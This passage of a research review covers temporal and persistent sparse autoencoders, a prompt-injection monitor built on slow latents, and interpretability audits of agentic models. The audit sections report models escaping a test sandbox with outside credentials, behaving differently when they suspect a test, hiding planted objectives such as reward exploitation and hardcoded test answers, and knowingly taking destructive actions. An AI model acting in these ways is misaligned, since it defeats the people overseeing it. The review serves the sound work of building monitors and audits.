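This term is low when neighbours have similar codes and tokens from different pairs don't. With two pairs, each logarithm, after the change of sign, is about 0.31 if codes are identical within pairs and have nothing in common between them. It is 0.69 if the code never changes or if no two tokens have anything in common. The comparison between pairs therefore prevents the easy solution of making every high-level latent constant. When Bhalla and colleagues removed this comparison and penalised only the distance between neighbouring codes, accuracy fell by 7 points in recovering the subject of a text and by 10 in recognising which passage a token came from.

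The dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, with an average of 20 active per token, and were trained on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b. In Gemma, the temporal SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE both explained 75% of the variance, and automatic descriptions of their latents were equally accurate. In Pythia, the descriptions were slightly less accurate for the temporal SAE than for the Matryoshka SAE.

To measure smoothness, the researchers divided each active latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens by the change in the model's activation. Lower values mean smoother latents. In Gemma, the high-level latents scored 0.10 and the low-level latents 0.15, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for the corresponding groups in the Matryoshka SAE. The whole dictionary scored 0.13 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.14, so the loss mostly moved the fast changes into the low-level group. An analyst can now plot the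 smoother high-level latents separately from the low-level ones.

Simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately from temporal SAE codes than from ordinary ones. They identified parts of speech about equally well from both. When the second token in each training pair came from anywhere within a limited range of the preceding text, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Researchers therefore influence which timescale the dictionary favors when they choose the training pairs. Designs described in the next section instead learn a separate persistence for each latent during training.

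The researchers also joined unrelated texts, such as a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*. Different high-level latents rose and fell at the boundaries, while the strongest latents of ordinary SAEs switched on and off from word to word or stayed on throughout. Some temporal latents remained active after their text ended. After training, the encoder processes one activation at a time and has no memory of earlier ones, so this continued activity must come from information in the model's current activation.

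Steering tests on 30 concepts gave further support. Raising a high-level latent changed the subject of Gemma's text with less loss of coherence than raising a latent from the other dictionaries. Strong steering with ordinary latents tended to make the model repeat tokens. The difference makes sense because steering keeps a latent's activation high at every token, and the high-level latents already behave that way.

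The main drawback is memory use, since every batch must also include the neighbouring tokens. The method has only two groups, although language has more than two timescales. It also doesn't clearly reduce the splitting of features into several latents. According to the paper's text, the temporal SAE has fewer split features than the Matryoshka SAE, but the averages in the paper's table are 2.19 for the temporal SAE and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE, a difference well within the variation between features.

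### Following latents through training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a temporal SAE as a fixed set of coordinates for a model that changes during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. They trained one temporal SAE on the final model from the run on all problems, froze it, and applied it to checkpoints from separate runs on easy, medium and hard problems. This gives trajectories over both tokens and training steps in the same latent space.

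They counted latents whose link to reasoning words grew clearly in one training run but not in the other two, and found 5 for the run on easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. These counts were a misleading guide to which training worked, because medium problems improved the models most and hard problems least. The run on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning latents and strengthened ones for surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry.

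Freezing the dictionary makes the checkpoints comparable, but a feature that develops only in the run on hard problems may have no latent, because the dictionary wasn't trained on that model's activations. A direction's meaning could also change as the weights change, while its label stays the same.

### Latents that are almost always on

Sparse dictionaries contain some dense latents, which are active on many tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are artifacts of training. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. Far fewer dense latents appeared, which suggests that they come from the model's activations. Among the original dense latents, some tracked position in the text, some carried part of speech or the first letter of the coming word, and some affected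 how certain the model was about the next token. Others reconstructed a leading principal component.

A latent that is always on can make unrelated states look alike. The codes (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but without the first latent their similarity is 0. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average code before comparing tokens within stories, which removes any constant contribution. Subtracting the average doesn't remove a dense latent that varies, and one that tracks position would make the codes of every text drift in the same direction, whatever the subject.

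Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that changes sign. If the quantity falls steadily from 1 to −1, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (0, 1). A straight line in the model's state becomes a path with a right-angled corner, and counting dimensions would give two variables instead of one. Once the analyst has identified the pair, subtracting one latent from the other restores the line.

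### Sets that change with an adjective

Small changes in wording also disturb the codes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If latents stand for separate properties, the second sentence should keep the latents for the shovel and add some for yellow. In a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved roughly this way.

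Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun deactivated some of the noun's original latents in language models. In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, typically 20% to 60% of those latents were no longer active, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The trend was broadly the same across models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters and several types of SAE. For TopK SAEs some loss is unavoidable, because a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive.

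In the main model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had inputs close to zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative inputs, so most had faded rather than been actively suppressed. The researchers think that interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain all the losses. They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, since Matryoshka SAEs, which aim to reduce it, showed similar trends.

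Part of the loss may be correct, since a latent for a noun that directly follows "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The measure also counts weak latents as much as strong ones. If a code changes from (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (5, 0, 0, 0), it loses three of its four active latents but moves by only about 3% of its length. A trajectory drawn from the latents' strengths could therefore be much steadier than the lost share suggests, while one drawn from the set of active latents could jump at a harmless adjective. Comparing two prompts by how many active latents they share is risky for the same reason. Bolik and colleagues found that this overlap matched human categories slightly less well than the cosine similarity of the model's own vectors, and was essentially unrelated to human judgements of how typical an object is of its category.

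### Dictionaries from different seeds

All these trajectories also depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their latents. ReLU SAEs shared more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Lubana and colleagues trained all their own SAEs because results from those published by other groups varied too much with the source.

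If latents with a counterpart in the other dictionary are no more active than the rest, only about 6 of the 20 active on a token will have one. Two analysts using different dictionaries could then plot the same text through the same model and have few axes in common. One might see a single latent stay active through a passage where the other sees three activate in turn. Both plots could be correct, but the number of active latents, when they switch, and the length of the path would all depend partly on the dictionary.

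Decoding the latents before plotting them removes some of this dependence. For a chosen group S, the decoded trajectory is

Σᵢ∈S zᵢ,ₜ dᵢ

which lies in the model's own state space. Opposite latents cancel there, and latents with similar directions give similar movements. In the example with three directions in a plane, decoding reduces the jump from 1.31 to 0.71. The rest is reconstruction error, and a second active latent would remove it. When S is the whole dictionary, two SAEs with low error must produce nearly the same decoded trajectory, whatever their seeds. Nothing guarantees this for a smaller group, such as the latents someone has labelled as related to deception, so a finding about one needs repeating with a dictionary trained from another seed.

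## Latents with their own timescales, and a prompt-injection monitor

Temporal SAEs and temporal feature analysis both follow slow content, but the researcher decides beforehand which part of the code should be slow. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead learn a separate timescale for every latent during training. Unlike a standard SAE, their dictionary also has a rule that carries its state from one token to the next. They used its slow latents to look for traces of an attack hundreds of tokens after a model had read it.

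### Persistence in ordinary latents

Luo and colleagues first asked whether ordinary latents last at all. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and projected the model's activation at each token onto the direction of each latent j. They then compared three averages:

R_j(τ) = (projection τ tokens after j was active − overall projection) / (projection while j is active − overall projection)

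If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 while the latent is active and 2 twenty tokens later, R_j(20) is 0.25.

In ordinary documents, the median R_j fell slowly and was still above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In control texts, made by joining sentences from different documents, the median reached zero much sooner. Power laws fitted to the two curves had exponents of about 0.32 for ordinary documents and 0.9 for the control. By these fits, the median at 512 tokens would be 14% of its value at 1 token in ordinary documents and 0.4% in the control.

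We can't tell from R_j whether a signal persists or keeps coming back. An article on cosmology mentions cosmology in every paragraph, so the projection would be high 500 tokens later even if the model had stored nothing in between.

In another test, Luo and colleagues multiplied each latent's past activation by a fitted weight and added the result to the SAE's reconstruction of a later token. Most of the weights were positive. With the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, activations from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the remaining error, and those from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22%. Activations from unrelated text removed none. The effect is real but very small, since that SAE leaves only about 7% of the variance unexplained, and 0.89% of that is about 0.06% of the total.

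Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, give independent evidence. They measured how similar a model's activations are at two positions in a text and found that the similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. SAE latents in deeper layers also stayed active for longer. Removing the persistent latents from the activations lowered the similarity, but removing a latent that doesn't persist did not.

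They checked the explanation on artificial 32-token sentences that a program generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol produced two at the next level down, so symbols higher in the tree had more tokens below them. In the fourth layer of a small transformer trained on these sentences, three hidden symbols contributed to the similarity over distances of up to about 2, 4 and 8 tokens, consistent with the number of tokens below each.

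### One coefficient per latent

A Persistent SAE has an ordinary encoder, which produces a sparse activation a_j(t) for latent j at token t. The decoder doesn't read this activation directly. It reads a running average:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here h is the dictionary's state, not the language model's. The coefficient λ_j lies between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it along with the encoder and decoder to improve the reconstruction. If carrying a latent forward helps reconstruct later tokens, its λ_j rises. The factor 1 − λ_j keeps h_j from growing without limit, because h_j settles at 1 when the latent's activation stays at 1, whatever the value of λ_j.

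Suppose a latent starts from zero, has an activation of 1 for 100 tokens, and then switches off. Its running average develops like this:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 active token | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| After 10 active tokens | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| After 100 active tokens | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 10 tokens after it switches off | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 100 tokens after it switches off | 0.00 | 0.23 |

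The formula used for the sentiment classifiers gives memory times of 1.4 and 100 tokens. The latent with λ = 0.99 has the 100-token memory, but a single token barely changes its value unless the encoder gives that token a very large activation.

The learned coefficients are mostly much smaller than 0.99. In Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, and the 95th percentile was about 0.44, which gives a memory time of little more than one token. When Luo and colleagues made all latents share one coefficient, it settled near 0.04, which gives almost no memory. The largest coefficient among their published examples is 0.918, for a Gemma latent that responds to cosmology and has a memory time of about 12 tokens. The cap of 0.999 would allow a memory time of 1,000 tokens, and some latents may come closer to it than the examples do, but the latents called "slow" here are usually slow only compared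 with a single word.

The distribution of coefficients hardly depended on their starting values or on the length of the training sequences. The median rose with model size, from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and the correlation between size and median across ten models was 0.93. However, these figures come from only one layer per model, and Cagnetta and Acevedo's results suggest that the layer's depth matters too.

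### Fast latents and slow latents

Adding the running average reduced accuracy only slightly. The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. But its decoder uses many more numbers, since old activations linger. About 20 latents are newly active at each token, while roughly 480 in Pythia and 560 in Gemma have a running average above zero. When Luo and colleagues limited every decoder to the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained 92.1% and 68.9%, and BatchTopK 92.9% and 71.7%. The gap in Gemma is small, but the running average didn't improve accuracy in that comparison.

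They also trained temporal feature analysis on the same 500 million tokens, and it explained only 62% of the variance in Gemma. The method's attention layer has about 1.07 billion parameters, whereas the Persistent SAE adds 16,384 coefficients to an ordinary dictionary. Lubana and colleagues trained their version on twice as many tokens, so the larger model may have needed more data.

Luo and colleagues called the 1% of latents with the highest λ_j slow and the half with the lowest λ_j fast. GPT-4o mini described each latent from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on new text. Its predictions for fast latents scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, as good as or better than for any ordinary dictionary. Those for slow latents scored 0.84 and 0.79. Typical fast latents responded to "function" in JavaScript or to "U.S. Pat. No.", and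 typical slow ones to a passage on cancer research or ethnic conflict. Slow latents were also active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones on nouns.

Those descriptions apply to the activations a_j, but the decoder uses the averages h_j. The difference is large for slow latents. On the smoothness measure from the previous section, where lower is smoother, the slow latents in Gemma scored 0.03 for their averages and 0.26 for their activations. Ordinary latents scored about 0.14. So the slow latents switch on and off more abruptly than ordinary ones, and their smooth trajectories come from the averaging. An auditor can't infer from a smooth curve in h_j that the model's own use of that direction changes smoothly.

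### Following the subject of a text

The averages of the slow latents carry information about the context. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from five subjects, including astronomy, business ethics and European history, and trained a linear classifier to tell which subject a single token came from. In Gemma, a classifier using the slowest 0.5% of the latents (about 82) reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 for the same number chosen at random and 0.83 for the whole dictionary. Ranking latents by λ_j worked nearly as well as choosing them with the subject labels, so an analyst could find most of the subject information without knowing the subjects.

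Averaging helps because the subject stays the same over many tokens while other details change with each token. If those details are independent from token to token, a running average with λ = 0.918 reduces them to about a fifth of their original size and leaves the lasting part intact. In one test text of four sentences on different subjects, tokens of the same subject were more similar than tokens of different subjects by 0.57 when compared using the averages of the slow latents, and by 0.03 using their raw activations.

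Luo and colleagues also tried averaging the latents of a finished BatchTopK SAE. With λ = 0.9 for every latent, the whole dictionary identified subjects with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But the averaged code explained only 25% of the variance in the activations, or 33% with a new decoder, so it was useless as a description of them. Learning a separate λ_j for each finished latent preserved the reconstruction, but the slowest 1% of latents then had an AUC of about 0.55. Training the latents and their timescales together is what gathers the subject information into a few latents. A plain average might still be better for someone who only wants a detector and doesn't care how many latents it uses.

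### Looking for an injection after the fact

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. The agent may do hundreds of tokens of other work before it acts on the instruction, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates such attacks on tool-using agents.

Luo and colleagues used existing AgentDojo runs by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in banking, travel and office work. They compared runs with no injection to failed attacks, in which the agent read the injected text but did not complete the attacker's goal. They left out successful attacks because those usually contain an obvious malicious act, such as a money transfer, which a monitor could flag without detecting the injection.

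They then ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B, a different and much smaller model. They trained a linear probe on its middle-layer activations at the last token of the untrusted text and tested it, without retraining, at points up to 350 tokens later. They did the same with the latents from each kind of dictionary. The fast latents and the ordinary SAEs gave the clearest signal at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slow latents kept more of their accuracy.

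Luo and colleagues suggest two sources for the lasting signal. The running average carries old activations forward, and the same slow latents may become active again because Gemma's own activations still contain information about the injection. The learned coefficients support the second explanation. With λ = 0.918, less than a trillionth of the original value would remain after 350 tokens, and even λ = 0.99 would leave only 3%. Unless the probe relied on latents much slower than the published examples, most of what it read at that distance must have entered the average recently. Gemma's attention can retrieve information from the injected text at any later token, so the persistence probably comes more from Gemma than from the dictionary's running average.

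To see whether these directions affect Gemma's judgement, the researchers cut each transcript at various distances after the untrusted text and asked Gemma whether it should be flagged, to be answered yes or no. For each dictionary they took the 128 latents with the largest probe weights and added up their directions, weighted by the probe, to get one vector v. They added v to Gemma's activation at the last token of the question, subtracted it in a separate run, and measured

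Δ = ½ [s(x + αv) − s(x − αv)]

where s is Gemma's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and α makes the push 10% as long as the activation x. If s is 0.4 after adding the vector and −0.2 after subtracting it, Δ is 0.3. The vector from the slow latents had the largest effect at every distance, and consistently in the direction of "yes". Vectors from the ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects.

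This shows that Gemma's answer responds to the slow directions, but not that Gemma normally uses them to reach its answer, because the researchers pushed along the directions and did not remove them. Δ measures a change of preference, not whether the answer was right.

The study's most important limit, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge, is that Gemma only processed finished transcripts. The study therefore establishes nothing about Llama-3.3-70B, the agent that acted in them. The researchers did not train a dictionary on Llama or intervene on its activations or tool choices, so the slow latents might not correspond to anything that influenced it.

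### Shortcuts in the injection data

A probe trained on AgentDojo can also score well by detecting something other than the injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied a common test that takes its harmless examples from other moments of the attacked runs. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes trained the standard way flagged a median of 80% of harmless conversations that matched an attacked one except for the injection, and they flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

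Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using separate clean runs as their harmless examples and probing them at the matching position. But an injection still makes the text longer, and in Kale and Vishwanath's data, position and length alone scored 0.65 to 0.75 even against matched clean conversations. Luo and colleagues also did not test harmless notices in the attack's format, so their slow latents may be tracking whether a formatted block addressed to the agent appeared earlier. That would be useful to a monitor in AgentDojo, but it could cause many false alarms on ordinary office documents.

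The remedy is to add such cases to the training data. When Kale and Vishwanath did so, the median false-alarm rate fell to 17% on the matched conversations and 11% on the notices, for applications the probe had seen in training. At a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Detection in new applications varied considerably across models.

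They also read the activations of the agents themselves, which are six open models, so their evidence is more relevant to an audit than evidence from a replay. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) goes further by using a probe on the acting agent to decide when to start its reply with a passage of reasoning. Both works use probes on the activations, and neither uses persistent latents. A fair test of Persistent SAEs would train one on the acting agent, include the harmless look-alikes, and check whether removing the slow directions changes what the agent does.

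### One latent acting on another

Written for all the latents at once, the update is

h(t) = Λh(t−1) + (I − Λ)a(t)

where I is the identity matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix with the coefficients λ_j on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each latent's past affects only its own future. This makes the rule easy to read, but it leaves out most of what made the recurrent networks in earlier sections interesting. The eigenvectors of Λ are simply the latent axes, and its eigenvalues are positive numbers below 1, so a state can fade but can't rotate as it did in the delay networks. Nor can one latent change how another is handled, as "not" did in the sentiment network. If the language model works out that "not good" is a criticism, a new latent may become active to represent the result, and the diagonal rule will record how long it lasts without recording what produced it.

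A full matrix would have a coefficient for every ordered pair of latents. For 16,384 latents, that is about 268 million coefficients, compared with 16,384 on the diagonal. A computer can handle that many, and the attention layer in temporal feature analysis has four times as many. It is harder to estimate the coefficients, and someone would then have to interpret them. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 100,000, one will follow the other directly about once in ten billion tokens, and Luo and colleagues trained on half a billion.

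They tried a small part of the full matrix. They kept an ordinary BatchTopK SAE fixed and let each latent's past activation contribute to the directions of eight others, for about 131,000 links, or 0.05% of all pairs. Linking each latent to those with the most similar directions improved the reconstruction most. Links to latents that tend to be active nearby in the text gave only a small gain over random links with the same overlap. They conclude that the useful past information lies mainly along each latent's own direction, which they take as support for the diagonal rule.

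This is fair for reconstruction, but reconstruction scores depend mostly on whatever explains the most variance. The modifier directions in the sentiment network explained little variance, yet they determined how the network processed "not bad". Luo and colleagues also warn that reconstruction may be a weak signal for interactions. In a separate analysis, they found that latents on the same topic become active together, and that the latents that usually activate with a given latent stay more active for up to 256 tokens when a new document continues the previous subject.

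### Changes during image generation

Two other methods combine a sparse dictionary with a transition rule that lets any dimension affect any other. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators. A diffusion model starts from noise and applies the same network many times to remove it, so each time step is a denoising step.

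Yeung and colleagues took the activations at six of these steps. They first fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before, then replaced every activation after the first with what the prediction missed:

rᵢ = xᵢ − (Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Finally, they trained a single SAE on the first activation and the five residuals together, so one code describes a whole trajectory. The dynamics are therefore learned before the dictionary rather than jointly with it.

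Suppose some content appears at the third step and stays, so its values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the fitted rule predicts no change, the residuals are zero except for a 1 at the third step, and a latent can mark when the content arrived. Multiplying the residuals forward by the W's then recovers the full path. Yeung and colleagues fitted a separate matrix for each of five transitions at each of 64 image positions, about 524 million coefficients in total, nearly twice as many as in the full matrix for 16,384 latents.

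On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the latents had most of their effect on one transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the plain trajectories. The plain SAE explained more of the activations (58% against 47%) but less of the residuals (18% against 31%), so the reconstruction target determined what the latents described.

The researchers then changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known steps. They inferred the step from the five latents that changed most and were right 60% of the time. With the plain SAE, they were right 25% of the time, which is chance. The method also located changes in a second image generator, the transformer DiT-XL/2. Yeung and colleagues did not test the method on a language model.

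Their method needs trajectories of a fixed length, so it suits the layers of a language model better than its tokens. Kayal and Dashti fitted a linear map across layers, but without a dictionary. An obvious next experiment would be to combine the two approaches, which could show at which layer a piece of content enters the residual stream.

### One matrix for several basins

*Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) does train the encoder, dynamics matrix and decoder together. The encoder turns the state x into a sparse code z, the matrix K advances the code by one step, and the linear decoder D turns it back into a state. The forecast n steps ahead is DKⁿz. The loss penalises forecast and reconstruction errors, the difference between the advanced code and the code of the true later state, and the size of the code's entries.

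Many systems have several attractors, each with a basin, the set of starting states that end up there. A single linear rule generally can't describe them all if the encoder is continuous, but a sparse code can make this possible by using different entries for different basins. The one-unit system from the section on multitask networks, x → x + 0.1(x − x³), settles at 1 or −1 depending on where it starts. Near either point, the distance to it is multiplied by about 0.8 at each step. The code could be (1, x − 1, 0, 0) in the right-hand basin and (0, 0, 1, x + 1) in the left-hand one. A single matrix that keeps the first and third entries and multiplies the others by 0.8 then works in both. From x = 1.2, it predicts a next value of 1.16, compared with the true value of 1.147. The active entries indicate the basin, and their values give the position within it.

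The trained models learned codes of this sort without basin labels. On 15 two-dimensional systems, their forecasts 1,000 steps ahead had 23 to 32 times less squared error than a dense-code model's. For states well inside a basin, groups of similar active sets matched the basins one to one in 175 of 225 training runs for the main design, and in none for the dense model. Near the boundaries, the active sets were unreliable. Moving the active entries' values to randomly chosen inactive entries raised the average error over 21 steps from 0.011 to about 2,060, so the forecasts depend on which entries are active. On ten chaotic systems, the advantage at the longest horizon was smaller, a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

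All these systems are small, fully observed and free of noise, and none is a language model. They also run on their own from a starting state, whereas a language model receives a new token at every step and its state in token time is the whole context. Anyone fitting a matrix K from one token's code to the next would have to treat the new token and the earlier context as noise, or include them as extra inputs.

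## Audits of large agentic models

An agentic model pursues a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Auditors check whether it also pursues goals its developers didn't intend, which its behaviour alone may not reveal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test can produce the same transcript as one that would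 behave well anyway, so auditors look for differences in internal activity.

### What internal evidence has to provide

The latents an auditor uses as coordinates have to cover the concepts that matter to the audit. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to include a latent for it. Hidden aims may be rare in the training text, so they could need very large dictionaries. But larger dictionaries also had a larger share of latents that were never active, about 2% in the dictionary with 1 million entries, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Making the dictionary 32 times larger gave only about 11 times as many active latents.

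The signal also has to last through a long run. It has to come from the model that acts, unlike the signal in the previous section's prompt-injection monitor. Even in that model, a latent labelled "deception" may be active because the text is about deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different.

False alarms become a serious problem in long runs. If a monitor checks one latent at every token and gives a false alarm on one token in 10,000, a run of 100,000 tokens produces ten false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% per run, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in ten million tokens, or one in ten billion for each latent if the monitor checked 1,000. These limits assume that errors are independent, but errors probably cluster on neighbouring tokens, which makes the limits less strict.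 An auditor therefore has to measure the rate on whole harmless runs that resemble the suspicious ones.

All this must also be cheap enough to do on many runs.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can measure whether a tool helps auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking them to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Later work replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, but audited only the same model.

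Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models then received either milder or stronger training not to confess to the behaviour.

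The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. It audited every target 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't need access to activations, raised this to 58.0%. It used an auxiliary model to write up to 100 varied openings, had the target continue each one as plain text, and gave the agent the results.

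SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested four other internal tools:

- the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer
- activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words
- two ways of steering the target towards honesty or confession

As a group, the five internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

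The clearest gain from SAEs came on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use activations. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the gain from SAEs may be smaller on new models.

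With another target, the agent failed to use good evidence from the SAE. The target hardcoded answers to test cases instead of solving the problem, and the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding.

This trial of dictionaries was fairly limited. The SAE tool always returned latents from the same 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't inspect the latents in a conversation it chose. The dictionary came from the original Llama model, so it might have no latents for anything the fine-tuning added. A better interface or a new dictionary could change the ranking.

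The benchmark also can't provide a false-alarm rate for harmless models, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

Asking a model directly is cheap enough to use on live traffic. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harmful activity right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the expensive classifier is always right, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The system looks for harmful use by people, and a model hiding an aim of its own might not report it. Still, an internal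 monitor for harmful use would have to improve on these figures to justify its cost.

### Dictionaries in system cards

Anthropic has also used dictionaries on its production models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. It publishes each model's safety tests in a system card. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with SAE latents as a practical tool, along with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another and the output.

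For Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on activations about two thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods. The labels of the latents include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the latents that mattered for the model's behaviour, Anthropic used gradient attribution. In its usual form, this estimates the contribution of latent i to an output score s as

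zᵢ (dᵢ · ∂s/∂h)

where zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its direction, and the derivative measures how s responds to a tiny change in the activation h. If the value is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2, so removing the latent should lower the score by about 2. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly all the way. Removing a strong latent is a large change, so an auditor should also remove it and see what the model does.

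According to the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An auditor could hardly establish this awareness from the actions alone, which look the same whether or not the model recognises that it is breaking a rule.

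The claim that the model recognises a transgression is also hard to test. A latent for bypassing security could be active because the model recognises that it lacks permission, or because the task involves security. A useful control would be to have the model take the same action with the user's explicit permission. If the latent stays equally active, its activity isn't evidence that the model recognises a transgression.

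Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) kept the company's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the company's sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Readers can't tell how much a dictionary contributed to an overall verdict that combines so many sources. To measure this, an auditor has to run the assessment both with and without the dictionary, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

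### Coordinates made of words

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposed a rival to the SAE's axes, based on what an activation makes a model likely to say. The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a tiny push at layer ℓ and token t on the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, t′. Averaging this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

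J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, normalising the result and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later. J_ℓ includes the effects that attention carries to later tokens, which Fernando and Guitchounts' Jacobians left out because they treated each token in isolation.

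Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions overlap, as SAE latents do. Usually only a few are strongly active at once. The paper defines the "J-space" as the set of states that are nonnegative combinations of a small number of these directions.

The averaging keeps a direction's general tendency but can hide context-specific effects that an auditor needs to know about. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "trick" by 1 in every context, while a push along another raises it by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The lens shows an effect of 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, although the second has the larger effect in every context. Context-dependent effects are fairly common in smaller networks. In Mante and colleagues' network, for example, motion evidence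 had a lasting effect on the choice in only one of the two contexts.

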